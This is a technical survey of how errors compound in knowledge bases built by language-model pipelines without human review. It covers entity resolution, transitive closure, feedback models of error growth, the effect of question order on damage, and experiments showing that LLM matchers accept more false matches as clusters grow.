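# Compounding errors in knowledge bases that language-model agents build without human review

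## How a knowledge base grows without human review, and how an accepted error returns

A knowledge base is a store of statements about things in the world that programs can query. Its best-known use is web search, where a query such as "dylan protest songs" returns a list of songs as well as pages containing those words, because the search engine draws on a knowledge base. Most large knowledge bases today are knowledge graphs, whose statements link entities (people, companies, places, products) by named relations. Such a statement is a triple of subject, relation and object, as in (Bob Dylan, type, singer-songwriter). An ontology sets out the classes and relations that a knowledge base may use and the rules that connect them. *Machine Knowledge* (Weikum, Razniewski and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a rule that any person who wins a Grammy must be a musician, which would flag an erroneous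 record that Jeff Bezos won one.

People wrote the early knowledge bases by hand, which kept them small. From the 2000s, programs collected statements from web pages and text, but people still did several of the jobs. Hofer, Obraczka and colleagues (2024), in *Construction of Knowledge Graphs*, judged complete automation "not yet in reach" because people still had to choose the sources and develop the ontology. Bai, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AutoSchemaKG*, reported a pipeline with no manual step. A language model extracted the triples from 50 million documents and also created the classes, and the resulting graphs have more than 900 million nodes and 5.9 billion edges.

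The survey *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) favours letting agents (programs that let a language model choose and carry out a series of steps) propose changes to an ontology, while formal validators and human reviewers control acceptance. Without the reviewers, only automatic admission checks remain, which are tests that a proposed statement must pass before it enters the store. Any statement that passes can then be used as input to the next decision. A compounding error is an accepted error that causes further errors, either by implying them or by making them more likely, and it can start without an attacker.

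### One pipeline and five invented notices

Suppose a pipeline uses contract notices to build a knowledge base of companies that sell to public bodies. Two of these companies are Ardwen Marine, which sells boat parts in Hull, and Ardwen Medical, which sells hospital supplies in Leeds. Both often trade as "Ardwen Ltd".

| Notice | Supplier as printed | Goods | True supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ardwen Ltd, Hull | Pumps | Ardwen Marine |
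| 2 | Ardwen Ltd | Hoses and clamps | Ardwen Marine |
| 3 | Ardwen Marine, Hull | Hull paint | Ardwen Marine |
| 4 | Ardwen Ltd, Leeds | Sterile gloves | Ardwen Medical |
| 5 | Ardwen Medical, Leeds | Surgical dressings | Ardwen Medical |

In the extraction step, a language model turns each notice into triples, such as (Ardwen Ltd, supplies, pumps). Models do this well. Bai and colleagues had a second model compare extracted triples with the source text. The results were weakest for triples linking two entities in ordinary web pages, where 95.65% of the extracted triples were correct (precision) and the system extracted 84.64% of the correct triples (recall). If that precision held for all 414 million triples of that kind, about 18 million would still be wrong.

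The pipeline next performs **entity resolution**, also called record linkage, which decides which records refer to the same real thing. Comparing every pair of records is too slow for a large store, so a first pass, called blocking, picks out plausible candidates. A matcher, which may be a model or a fixed rule, then judges whether a record refers to the same thing as another record or a cluster, which is a set of records the system currently treats as one entity.

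Five notices make only ten pairs, so the matcher can compare them all. It accepts two pairs, correctly matching notices 1 and 2 but wrongly matching 2 and 4, because the names are identical and notice 2 gives no town. It rejects 1 and 4 because the towns differ. Many pipelines then apply transitive closure, which adds every match implied by accepted matches. Since 1 was matched to 2 and 2 to 4, this step matches 1 to 4 despite the earlier rejection. The store now has one cluster holding notices 1, 2 and 4, with 3 and 5 each on their own.

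That outcome contains a false merge (records of different entities in one cluster) and two false splits (records of one entity in different clusters), since notice 3 belongs with 1 and 2, and notice 5 with 4. The system accepted three pairs as matches and one is right, so precision is one third. It found one of the four true matches, so recall is one quarter. The false match rate measures only the matcher's errors. It is the share of truly different candidates that the matcher accepts as the same, which here is one in six. Closure then doubled the number of wrong pairs from one to two, without any further mistake by the matcher.

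**Placement in the ontology.** The merged company needs an industry class. To help the model classify an entity, the pipeline of Bai and colleagues gives it a sample of the entity's neighbours in the graph. For the merged Ardwen, these would be pumps, hoses, clamps and sterile gloves, from which the model could reasonably choose "medical supplier". That class is wrong for the boat-parts company that accounts for two of the three notices. Inspecting the classifier would reveal no fault, because it worked correctly on bad input.

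**Fusion and acceptance.** The pipeline combines the clustered records into a single entry and settles any conflicts between them. Hofer and colleagues list the usual tactics, including taking the most frequent or the most recent value. A rule that every company has one registered town would have caught the merge, because the cluster contains both Hull and Leeds. But if fusion runs first and keeps only the most recent town, it removes the conflict before the check runs. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026) points out that a check can also reject a correct answer if the ontology it is built on contains an error.

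In the next round, the pipeline compares new notices with the store as it now stands. Hofer and colleagues describe the simplest method, which adds each new record to the most similar cluster or opens a new one. They warn that wrong cluster decisions then go uncorrected and "can lead to further errors when new entities are added".

### Three routes back

An accepted error can return through logic, context or seeding. Each route carries the error by a different means, so stopping it would take a different measure for each.

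The stored statement logically implies other statements. If every artist is a person and Aphex Twin is an artist, a reasoning program will add that Aphex Twin is a person. Likewise, if every medical supplier belongs to the health sector, so does the merged Ardwen, and a report on health spending now includes boat pumps. The error spreads without any model making a new mistake, and a consistency check won't catch it because the derived statements agree with the rest of the store. Something similar happens in entity resolution when a system skips any question that earlier answers already settle. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (Gui and Shen, 2026) gives an example with three records in which one wrong answer produces two wrong decisions and the output is still logically consistent.

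An accepted error can return through context, when the pipeline includes stored material in the prompt for the model's next decision. Including it can be useful. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?*, feed the triples from their first extraction stage into the prompt for the second, so that the same thing keeps the same name throughout. But suppose a sixth notice reads "Ardwen Ltd, servicing of pumps", and the prompt includes Ardwen's stored class, medical supplier. The model may well write (Ardwen Ltd, services, infusion pumps), even though the notice refers to bilge pumps on harbour launches.

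In many pipelines, the matcher also receives the records already linked to a company as context when it judges a new record. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* that, on French supplier records, one falsely merged record made matchers more likely to accept other records from the company it actually belonged to. A false merge used as context makes further errors more likely, whereas logical inference from it makes them certain. A capable model might ignore the misleading cluster, but no rule limits which later decisions the cluster can affect.

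Seeding uses an accepted statement as the example, pattern or query for the next search. Hofer and colleagues describe how builders commonly train extraction models on statements from an existing source to avoid labelling examples by hand. If the merged Ardwen is one of the examples of a medical supplier, a program looking for similar companies will find others that sell hoses and clamps to harbours. The program adds these ship chandlers to the class, learns the phrases typical of them, and uses those phrases to find more chandlers. This movement of a learned category away from its original meaning is called semantic drift.

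Seeding can also hide possible matches. Hofer and colleagues advise comparing a new record only with entities of the same or a related type, which saves a great deal of computation. In the example, the store lists the merged Ardwen as medical, so a new notice that plainly comes from a marine supplier would not be compared with it. The false merge would then cause a false split that the matcher has no opportunity to correct.

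Removing the original error may not be enough. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a close analogue in agents that keep notes on past tasks. A wrong rule in memory steers the agent's actions, the record of those actions goes into memory, and the agent later draws the same wrong rule from the record. Deleting the first rule leaves both the record and the second rule in place. The paper's evidence for the full loop is only suggestive, because it consists of associations between earlier and later rules, but the point about deletion follows from the design of such a memory. To find the statements derived from a bad one, a system needs provenance, a record of where each statement came from and which other statements it rests on. This record is fairly easy to keep for logical consequences. It is harder to keep for a chandler wrongly listed as a medical supplier,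 because the entry cites a genuine notice and may not mention the example that led the search there.

### Errors that add up and errors that compound

Long pipelines lose accuracy even without feedback. If extraction gets 90% of items right and entity resolution, independently, gets 90% right, then 81% of items come through both steps correctly. These errors add up but do not compound, because each new item has the same 19% risk of error no matter how many bad items are already in the store.

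Compounding means that the risk itself depends on what the store contains. The following is an illustration, not a measurement. Let *f* be the share of the store that is already wrong, and let each new item be wrong with probability

*e* + *b*·*f*

where *e* is the error rate with a clean store and *b* is the strength of the feedback. Adding one item to a store of *N* items changes the wrong share, on average, by (*e* + *b*·*f* − *f*)/(*N* + 1). The share stops moving when *f* = *e* + *b*·*f*, which gives

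*f* = *e*/(1 − *b*).

Suppose the model's error rate on a clean store, *e*, is 2%. Without feedback (*b* = 0), the share of the store that is wrong settles at 2%. With the same *e*, it settles at 4% when *b* = 0.5 and at 20% when *b* = 0.9. When *b* is 1 or more, it rises until the entire store is wrong.

The effects of strong feedback also appear slowly, because each new item is a smaller part of a growing store. If a store starts with 1,000 correct items, *e* at 2% and *b* at 0.9, the wrong share reaches only about 4% by 10,000 items and takes roughly a million items to reach 10%. Someone auditing the store at 10,000 items could easily mistake it for the mild case, in which the wrong share settles at 4%.

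*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) estimates the intercept and slope of the same straight line for a working agent. The agent answers questions by writing database queries, grades its own attempts, and retrieves old attempts as precedents. It erred 32% of the time when none of the retrieved attempts were wrong, and its error rate rose by about 0.38 percentage points for each percentage point increase in the share that were wrong. Its grading accepted 76% of wrong attempts and 90% of right ones. Taking this grading into account, the paper's model predicts that 45% of the trusted attempts will be wrong, or 28% if the effect of wrong precedents is left out. The observed figure was 42%. These results come from one agent on one benchmark, and the slope is observational, so it might arise because hard questions attract bad precedents and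 are also hard to answer. The slope held up separately for simple, moderate and challenging questions, which makes that explanation less likely.

The straight line *e* + *b*·*f* is a convenient simplification. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a general form of the equation that replaces the line with a measured curve. In the paper's experiments, the chance that a model copied a falsehood rose with the number of false records it retrieved. Most runs ended either nearly free of errors or almost entirely wrong, so an average over the runs describes hardly any of them.

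### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical analysis can give the exact number of wrong facts that follow from one wrong answer, but only if its assumptions hold. The usual assumption is that errors are independent, which may not hold for matchers that get the same kind of company name wrong every time.

Controlled experiments change one thing and hold the rest fixed, so they can establish cause. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), one planted error led to mistakes that spread through an agent's memory from step to step, while the identical chain without it produced none. Experiments with planted errors don't measure how often errors get into real stores. Runs of whole record-linkage pipelines are closer to practice. They measure the net result on a complete dataset, accounting for any mistakes that later records correct, but they mix the effects of several causes in one score.

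Histories of systems that learned from their own output cover months or years, far longer than any laboratory run, but they usually describe a single run with no control. Audits of large databases count the wrong statements present, so they can show how common errors are. Showing that one error descends from another requires a record of where statements came from, or some substitute for it. In biology, software and curators have long labeled proteins, often by copying the label of a similar one, and Gilks and Audit describe the "chains of misannotation" that result.

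Researchers test a safeguard by running a pipeline with and without it, or by starting from a store with known errors and counting how many a repair removes. These results are the most useful for someone building a system, provided the test also counts the correct statements the safeguard throws away.

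## Mathematical analysis: how many facts one wrong answer corrupts

The practice of skipping questions that earlier answers already settle predates language models. In *Leveraging Transitive Relations for Crowdsourced Joins*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2014) paid people to judge whether pairs of records matched, and saved money by deducing some answers from others. Some deductions came from transitive closure, and others from the rule that if A matches B but B doesn't match C, then A doesn't match C. On Cora, a collection of citations in which one research paper can appear a hundred times under slightly different spellings, the number of paid tasks fell by 96.5%, but the F-measure, a single score combining precision and recall, fell from 79.8% to 74.3%. Wang and colleagues attributed the loss to answers deduced from wrong answers.

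Their design assumed that people answer correctly. *A Theoretical Analysis of First Heuristics of Crowdsourced Entity Resolution* (2017) kept that assumption when it analysed how many questions such methods need. Methods that use language models have since adopted the shortcut, and *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) lists both rules of deduction as ways to ask fewer questions.

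### Counting the damage

Gui and Shen worked out how much harm the shortcut does when answers can be wrong. Their system goes through a list of yes/no questions in some order, using a set of rules that connect the answers. When the answers accepted so far imply the next one, the system records it without querying the matcher. Otherwise it queries the matcher, accepts the answer and never rechecks it.

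The analysis measures the harm from a mistake by making one answer wrong, keeping all the others right, and counting the wrong facts at the end. This count, called the single-error damage, is zero if the system never asks the question that would have drawn the wrong answer. The baseline is a plain system that asks every question and stores every reply unchanged, so one wrong answer always produces one wrong fact. Amplification is the single-error damage averaged over all the places where the error could occur. A value of 1 means that skipping questions does no more harm than asking them all.

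If each answer is wrong independently with probability *ε*, the expected number of wrong facts is *ε* times the sum of the single-error damages, plus a remainder of order *ε*² from runs with two or more errors. The remainder shrinks quickly as the matcher improves but grows with the number of questions, so ignoring it is safest with an accurate matcher and a modest number of questions.

### Rules with one premise

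Suppose the pipeline includes four questions: is Ardwen Medical a bilge-pump maker, a pump maker, a machinery maker, and a manufacturer? Each class implies the next. The right answer is "no" all four times, because the company only distributes other firms' products. A wrong "yes" to "bilge-pump maker" would make all four facts wrong, but the pipeline accepts it only if that question comes before the other three. Once the pipeline has a correct "no" for any of the broader classes, it can deduce that the company doesn't make bilge pumps, and it skips the question. In a random order the bilge-pump question comes first one time in four, so this error corrupts an average of 4 × 1/4 = 1 fact.

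Gui and Shen prove that this cancellation is general for rules that connect two facts at a time, including rules that two facts can't both be true. An error that would change *k* facts is accepted with probability 1/*k* under a random order, so it corrupts one fact on average, or none if the rules alone already determine the answer. They call this a conservation law. Individual runs vary widely around the average: in the pump example, three runs out of four have no wrong facts and the fourth has every fact wrong.

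The law holds only if the order is random. If the system always starts with the narrowest class and works along the chain, it accepts every wrong "yes". A single error then corrupts 4, 3, 2 or 1 facts depending on where it falls, an average of 2.5. Starting with the broadest class is far better here. The correct "no" to "manufacturer" determines all the other answers, and the only error the system can accept is a wrong "yes" to "manufacturer" itself, which corrupts one fact.

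A pipeline should not always start with the broadest question, because that order limits false additions but maximizes the number of facts that a wrong "no" can remove. For a company that does make bilge pumps, all four answers should be "yes", and a wrong "no" to "manufacturer" removes all four facts. A builder who knows which kind of error a matcher tends to make can choose the order accordingly, and one who doesn't know can shuffle the questions.

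Matching the plain system is also a modest standard, because a system could ask all four questions and then choose the consistent set of answers closest to the replies. Three correct "no" replies would then override one wrong "yes" to "bilge-pump maker", and no facts would be corrupted. Gui and Shen prove that this joint method prevents all damage from any single error that would change three or more facts. However, it has to ask every question, which the shortcut was meant to avoid.

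### Inherited properties

Many ontology rules combine two facts to imply a third. If Ardwen Marine is a medical supplier, and medical suppliers must keep batch records, then Ardwen Marine must keep batch records. Suppose medical suppliers must meet 100 such requirements, none of which apply to a boat-parts company like Ardwen Marine. All 100 conclusions about Ardwen Marine would then be false because of one false premise, that it is a medical supplier.

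A wrong "yes" to that premise is harder to block than the wrong "yes" about bilge pumps, because one correct answer is no longer enough. The system can rule out the premise only if, for at least one requirement, it has already learned both that medical suppliers must meet it and that Ardwen Marine does not have to.

The chance of this is easy to calculate. Give every question a random time between 0 and 1, and let the question about Ardwen's class come at time *u*. For any one requirement, both of the other questions have come earlier with probability *u*². With *k* requirements, none of the pairs is complete with probability (1 − *u*²)^*k*. Averaging over *u* gives the chance that the system accepts the error, and an accepted error makes *k* + 1 facts wrong, so

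mean damage = (*k* + 1) × ∫₀¹ (1 − *u*²)^*k* d*u* ≈ 0.89 × √*k*.

For *k* = 100, the system accepts the error in about 9% of orders. The damage in those orders is 101 facts, so the mean over all orders is about 9 facts. The mean damage is greater when rules have more premises, growing as *k*^(1 − 1/*s*) for rules with *s* premises. With three premises and 100 rules, it is about 19 facts.

Some of the wrong facts are about medical suppliers in general. Suppose the system has wrongly accepted that Ardwen Marine is a medical supplier, then asks whether Ardwen Marine must keep batch records and gets a correct "no". It deduces from those two answers that medical suppliers need not keep batch records, which is false, and so never asks about it. For each requirement, there is one question about Ardwen Marine and one about medical suppliers, and whichever comes last gets the wrong answer. Under a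 random order, about half of the 100 consequences are therefore false statements about medical suppliers as a class. Each fact in this model belongs to a single rule, so the error spreads no further. In a real ontology, a false statement about the class would also affect the other companies in it.

The average amplification across all questions is still small. The example has 201 questions, and an error in any of 200 of them corrupts exactly one fact, so the average is about 1.04. Almost all of the risk comes from the remaining question. If a pipeline can double-check a few answers, this is a good reason to check class membership, which many rules use, instead of spreading the checks evenly.

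Gui and Shen proved the formula only for this arrangement, in which the rules share one premise and do not otherwise overlap. They conjecture that, up to a constant factor, no set of such rules does worse for a false addition if *k* is replaced by the number of facts the error would make true. Their simulations on small random rule sets agree with the conjecture. They have no corresponding bound for false omissions.

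### One entity: the damage depends on path lengths

Entity resolution also uses a rule with two premises (A matches B, B matches C), but its analysis is much more complete. If *m* records all belong to one entity, the right answer to every question is "same" and the only possible error is a wrong "different".

If all the answers are correct, the system asks exactly *m* − 1 questions and deduces the rest. With each record drawn as a point and each of these questions as a line, the result is a tree, a network with exactly one path between any two points. If the answer on one line is wrong, the system marks the two groups of records at either end as different and skips every later question between them, so it never gets the correct answers that would have joined them. This splits the tree into two parts, and if one has *a* records and the other *m* − *a*, the output wrongly separates *a* × (*m*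 − *a*) pairs.

Add this up over all the lines in the tree. A pair of records is separated by an error on any line of the path between them, so each pair contributes the length of its path. The expected number of wrong pairs is therefore approximately

*ε* × (the sum of the path lengths between all pairs of records).

Mathematicians call this sum the Wiener index. For a single entity, the formula also gives an upper limit at any error rate, provided that errors are independent.

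Eight records make 28 pairs. At a 2% error rate the possibilities look like this:

| Questions asked | Sum of path lengths | Expected wrong pairs | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 28 pairs | 28 | 0.56 | 1 |
| One record against the other seven (a star) | 49 | 0.98 | 1.75 |
| Each record against the next (a chain) | 84 | 1.68 | 3 |

The star and the chain both use seven questions and differ only in which pairs those questions cover. In the star, any error cuts off one record and loses 1 × 7 = 7 pairs, so the losses from an error on each of the seven lines add up to 49. In the chain, an error at either end also loses 7 pairs, but an error in the middle loses 4 × 4 = 16. Allowing for runs with several errors changes little at this size. The true expected loss is between 0.94 and 0.98 pairs for the star and between 1.55 and 1.68 for the chain.

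No tree has a smaller sum than the star. The best order is thus to pick one record, called the pivot, and compare it with all the others first. Gui and Shen credit this procedure to *Crowdsourcing algorithms for entity resolution* (2014). Its amplification never reaches 2, however large the entity. Other orders get steadily worse as the entity grows:

| Order of questions | Growth of amplification with *m* records | At 100 records |
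|---|---|---|
| Pivot | 2(*m* − 1)/*m* | 1.98 |
| Random | in proportion to *m*^(1/3) | 9.7 |
| Most similar first, similarity in two dimensions | at least in proportion to √(*m*/log *m*) | 16.5 |
| Most similar first, similarity in one dimension | (*m* + 1)/3 | 33.7 |

All of these growth rates are proved. The figures of 9.7 and 16.5 come from simulation, and the other two are exact.

Most-similar-first does badly because it links each record to its near neighbours, which form long chains. If records differ only in their date, for example, they vary in one dimension, and the tree is a single line from the earliest to the latest. Wang and colleagues recommended taking the likeliest matches first and found that it saved many questions, so an order that saves questions can also be among the most fragile. The theorem doesn't show that this happens with modern text embeddings, which have hundreds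 of dimensions. In three or more dimensions, its lower limit falls below the growth rate for random order, so it doesn't establish which order is worse.

### When errors are no longer rare

The formula multiplies the error rate by a fixed number, so at high enough error rates it predicts that more than 100% of pairs are wrongly separated. To see what happens below that point, Gui and Shen simulated one entity of 100 records, with 200 runs at each error rate. The table shows what share of the 4,950 pairs the output wrongly separated in the simulation, next to the share the formula predicts.

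| Error rate | Pivot, formula | Pivot, simulated | Random, formula | Random, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 9.7% | 8.2% |
| 2% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 19.5% | 17.0% |
| 5% | 9.9% | 9.4% | 48.6% | 32.0% |
| 10% | 19.8% | 17.4% | 97.3% | 45.8% |
| 20% | 39.6% | 33.5% | over 100% | 60.4% |

For the pivot order, the formula remains a good approximation even at a 10% error rate. For random order, it is already far off at 5%, because paths are long and several errors often fall on the same path, but a pair can only be lost once. The pivot order loses fewer pairs than random order at every rate tested. At a 10% error rate, the pivot order loses 17.4% of pairs and random order loses 45.8%. With 200 records, the gap is slightly wider (17.9% against 50.2%).

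Which rows of the table matter depends on how good the matcher is. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) tested language models on records from sanctions lists, and by late 2025 the best F-measure was above 98%. A matcher that good belongs in the top rows, but even there, a 1% error rate leads to a loss of 8% of pairs when the order is random.

### A false merge stays between two entities

With several entities in the store, the matcher can also wrongly answer "same". Gui and Shen prove that if this is the only wrong answer, it damages only the two entities it joins, however many others there are. A wrong link between Ardwen Marine and Ardwen Medical can mix up the notices of those two companies, but it can't affect a third, because the matcher correctly answers "different" whenever it compares the third company with either of them. In simulations with three records per entity, the mean damage was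 2.10 wrong pairs with two entities in the store, 2.11 with three and 2.08 with five, compared with an exact value of 2.09.

A wrong "same" can cause false splits as well as false merges. Once a medical notice is in the marine cluster, the system correctly answers "different" when it compares the other medical notices with marine records, but this also separates them from the misplaced notice. Under the pivot order, if each entity has *s* records, one misplaced record is wrongly grouped with *s* records and wrongly separated from *s* − 1, for a total of 2*s* − 1 wrong pairs. The average over all pairs that could draw a wrong "same", including those the system never asks about, is just under 2.

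Random order is worse, though how much worse is not fully settled. The exact mean damage is 1.61 for entities of two records and 2.09 for three. Simulation gives about 5.7 at 16 records and 23 at 128, where the margin of error is large. Gui and Shen conjecture that the damage grows as *s*^(2/3), but they have proved only that it grows no faster than *s*.

Locality limits the damage from each false merge but not the number of false merges. The number of pairs that could be wrongly merged grows roughly with the square of the number of entities. For 100 entities of 10 records each, compared without blocking, the formula for the pivot order gives the expected number of wrong pairs as 8,100 times the rate of wrong "different" answers plus 940,500 times the rate of wrong "same" answers. A false match rate of 1 in 1,000 would then produce more wrong pairs than missing 1 true match in 10. Blocking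 removes most of the potential false matches before the matcher compares them, but the pairs that remain are the ones that are easy to confuse.

### The test on Cora

Gui and Shen then replaced the simulated errors with a real model's errors. They took the 23 papers in Cora with at least 20 citation records each and had Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from 2024, judge whether pairs of records referred to the same paper. All 62,423 pairs did, but the model answered "different" for 6.6% of them. They saved the answers and replayed them, changing only the order.

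Random order lost 15.3% of pairs and the pivot order lost 8.1%, as the theory would suggest. Most-similar-first lost only 5.7%, less than the model's error rate, an advantage that does not follow from the theory. It did better because it relies on comparisons between nearly identical citations, which are easy to match. The model was wrong on 2.2% of the questions this order relies on, compared with 8.4% for the pivot order and 8.6% for random order.

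To check this, they kept the number of errors for each paper the same but scattered them at random among its pairs. Amplification, over 30 matched runs, changed as follows:

| Order | Errors where the model made them | Same errors, scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Pivot | 1.37 | 1.73 |
| Random | 2.19 | 3.55 |
| Most similar first | 0.85 | 3.48 |

When the errors were scattered, most-similar-first order was about as bad as random order. Its success on Cora therefore came from where the model's errors fell, and the tree it builds is as fragile as the theory predicts. A pipeline can benefit from this order only if its matcher is more reliable on similar records.

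Most-similar-first's lead over the pivot order is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 9.6 percentage points in its favour to 6.0 points against it. The pivot order's advantage over random order is more certain. Its interval is 1.4 to 18.7 points, and the advantage appeared at every error rate from about 1% to 20% when the threshold for answering "same" was varied.

When the test included similar but different papers, so that false merges were possible, the pivot order produced the fewest wrong pairs: 2,603, against 2,759 for most-similar-first and 3,347 for random order. Most-similar-first made the most false merges because the most similar pairs now included records of different papers. All of these results come from one small model and one dataset. A second model classified almost every pair as "different", so every order performed the same, and Gui and Shen left it out of the comparison.

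### Errors that arrive together

Cora already shows that real errors aren't independent, and other data suggest that they can cluster much more tightly. *OpenSanctions Pairs* found that language models' mistakes were concentrated in two kinds of case. The models missed matches between names in different scripts, such as Latin and Cyrillic, and they treated trivial errors in a date or an identifier as proof that two records differed.

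The script problem can split a company that has five records in Latin script and five in Cyrillic. If the matcher gets every comparison across scripts wrong and every other comparison right, it produces two clusters of five and loses 25 of the 45 pairs. Comparing the records in any order gives the same result, as does comparing all 45 pairs, so the amplification is exactly 1. The errors have not compounded in the theory's sense, but more than half the pairs are still wrong. Low amplification therefore implies an accurate result only when the matcher itself makes few errors.

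Part of the analysis holds even if errors are not independent. For one entity, the number of facts a single wrong answer corrupts depends only on where the answer falls in the tree, whatever caused the error. Calculating an expected loss from this requires assuming that errors are independent and equally likely everywhere.

### Going back over accepted answers

The assumption that the system never revisits an answer holds for many pipelines, but designers can choose otherwise. *Fault-Tolerant Entity Resolution with the Crowd* (2015) keeps the votes for and against each match and lets later votes overturn an earlier decision. *TransClean* (2025) runs the matcher on the deduced pairs and treats disagreement as a sign that a cluster contains a false match. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) describes pipelines that replace transitive closure with a direct comparison of two clusters before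 joining them.

*Clustering with Noisy Queries* (Mazumdar and Saha, 2017) bounds the number of questions needed to recover the true clusters when a matcher errs independently with probability *p* and always gives the same answer to the same question. For *n* records and *k* entities, about *nk* log *n*/(1 − 2*p*)² questions are enough with high probability, up to a constant factor, and no method can succeed with fewer than about *nk*/(1 − 2*p*)². The extra questions compare a record with many members of a cluster instead of one, so that the correct answers outvote the wrong ones. This can't work for very small entities, because a record with only one true partner has only one question that could reveal the match. Voting also doesn't help when most of the answers share a mistake, as with the two scripts.

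The pivot order has a guarantee that holds even when errors are frequent or not independent. *Query-Efficient Correlation Clustering* (2020) describes a version that picks a pivot at random, groups it with every record that matches it, removes that group and repeats. Ailon and colleagues had proved that the resulting clusters disagree with the matcher's answers, on average, at most three times as often as the best-fitting clusters would. This also limits how often the clusters disagree with the truth. If *w* of the matcher's answers are wrong, the true clusters disagree with the answers on exactly *w* pairs, so the best-fitting clusters disagree on at most *w*. On average, the pivot method then disagrees with the answers on at most 3*w* pairs and with the truth on at most 4*w*, so its average amplification is at most 4.

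Even this guarantee holds only if the matcher's answer about two records stays the same whatever else the store contains. Matchers that take the whole cluster as input don't meet this condition. Han and colleagues found that these matchers' errors depend on how many records the cluster holds and whether one of them is already wrong.

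## Controlled experiments on matching records to growing clusters

Han and colleagues tested whether a model's answer about a new record depends on the size of the cluster. They kept the new record the same, varied how many correct records the model saw beside it, and counted how often the model wrongly grouped the new record with the others.

The records come from FOPPA, a database of French public contracts awarded from 2010 to 2020. About three quarters of its winning suppliers have a valid registry number, whose first nine digits (the SIREN) identify a legal entity. Branches of one company share a SIREN, but separate subsidiaries of a group don't. The experiments used SIRENs as the correct answers, so nobody had to label pairs by hand. The prompts gave the models only the company name, city and postcode from each record.

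The experiment used all 266 companies with at least 17 records. For each, Han and colleagues took 16 records at random to form a cluster and held back a seventeenth as a true match. They also picked two false candidates from other companies, one with the name closest to the first member's and one with the name closest to that of any of members 9 to 16. That gave 266 true candidates and 532 false ones.

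The prompt listed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 cluster members, described them as verified records of one legal entity, and asked whether the new record belonged to that entity. Each longer list contained the shorter ones. An answer counted as a match if the model gave "yes" a probability above 50%.

### More members, more false matches

| Model | False match rate, 1 member | False match rate, 16 members | Recall, 1 member | Recall, 16 members |
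|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.8% | 25.0% | 22.6% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.1% | 37.6% | 22.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.5% | 36.8% | 18.4% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.4% | 33.8% | 42.5% | 81.2% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 4.1% | 17.7% | 14.3% | 44.4% |
| Mistral-24B | 0.4% | 24.1% | 2.6% | 62.4% |

The false match rate rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points in these six open models. For Qwen2.5-32B, 173 false candidates went from rejected to accepted and only one went the other way. Most of the rise had occurred by the time the prompt held four members, when the same model's false match rate was already about 30%.

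Two closed models showed the same pattern on a random sample of 100 of the companies. With extended reasoning off, the rate rose from 0.5% to 24.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0% to 22.0% for Claude Haiku 5.5. With its default reasoning on, Sonnet 5 still rose from 4.5% to 25.0%.

Qwen2.5-32B's false match rate rose from 2.1% to 23.4% even among candidates whose name differed from every member's. The effect therefore isn't explained by the false candidates that had exactly the same name as a member, which are nearly impossible to reject from a name and a city. The rise also didn't depend on adding a lookalike to the cluster. Some candidates were chosen to resemble the first member, which was in the prompt from the start, and the models still accepted many more of them once the other 15 members were there.

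### Why this is a lower bar for acceptance

Recall also rose, so a larger cluster helped the models find true matches. A model can accept more true matches either because it separates them from false ones better or because it accepts all candidate matches more readily.

The ROC curve separates how readily a model accepts candidates from how well it distinguishes true ones from false ones. It plots recall against the false match rate at every threshold, from accepting nothing to accepting everything. Accepting candidates more readily moves a model along its curve, while distinguishing them better raises the curve. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen true candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

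Growing the cluster from one member to 16 raised the area under the curve by only 0.05 to 0.08, for example from 0.72 to 0.80 for Qwen2.5-32B. The models judged somewhat better, but most of the change was movement along the curve.

Han and colleagues also raised the threshold for 16-member clusters until the false match rate fell back to its level for one-member clusters. If larger clusters had much improved the models' judgement, recall at this threshold should have been well above its level for one-member clusters. Only Qwen3-32B gained clearly, from 42.5% to 51.6%. Recall was slightly higher for Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-24B. It was lower for Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo-2-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, which dropped from 18.0% to 10.7%.

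With one member in the cluster, Qwen2.5-32B accepted about 49 true candidates and 24 false ones, so 67% of its matches were correct. With 16 members, it accepted about 233 true candidates and 196 false ones, and the correct share fell to 54%.

It can sometimes be reasonable for a matcher to accept records into large clusters on weaker evidence, since a company with many known branches probably does produce more of the incoming records. That reason didn't apply in this experiment, because clusters of every size had the same mix of one true candidate and two false ones.

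Han and colleagues explain the shift with a model of similarity by the psychologist Amos Tversky, in which shared features make two things seem more alike and distinctive features make them seem less so. Each record added to the cluster brings another city, legal form or word that a false candidate may share. The features that set the candidate apart stay the same, so they count for relatively less.

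### Length, order and sixteen separate chances

A longer prompt might by itself make a model more likely to accept a match. To test this, Han and colleagues listed the first member 16 times, which lengthens the prompt without adding information. The false match rate fell in five models (from 4.5% to 1.7% for Qwen2.5-32B) and rose only in Mistral-24B, from 0.4% to 1.5%. Reversing the order of the 16 members changed the rate by less than one percentage point in every model.

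A cluster with sixteen members also gives a false candidate sixteen chances to resemble one of them. To account for this, Han and colleagues asked each model about every member separately and counted a match if any answer was "yes", as a simple pairwise matcher would.

| Model | False match rate, members judged separately | False match rate, members shown together |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3% | 25.0% |
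| Qwen2.5-14B | 25.4% | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.1% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.2% | 33.8% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 21.1% | 17.7% |
| Mistral-24B | 7.3% | 24.1% |

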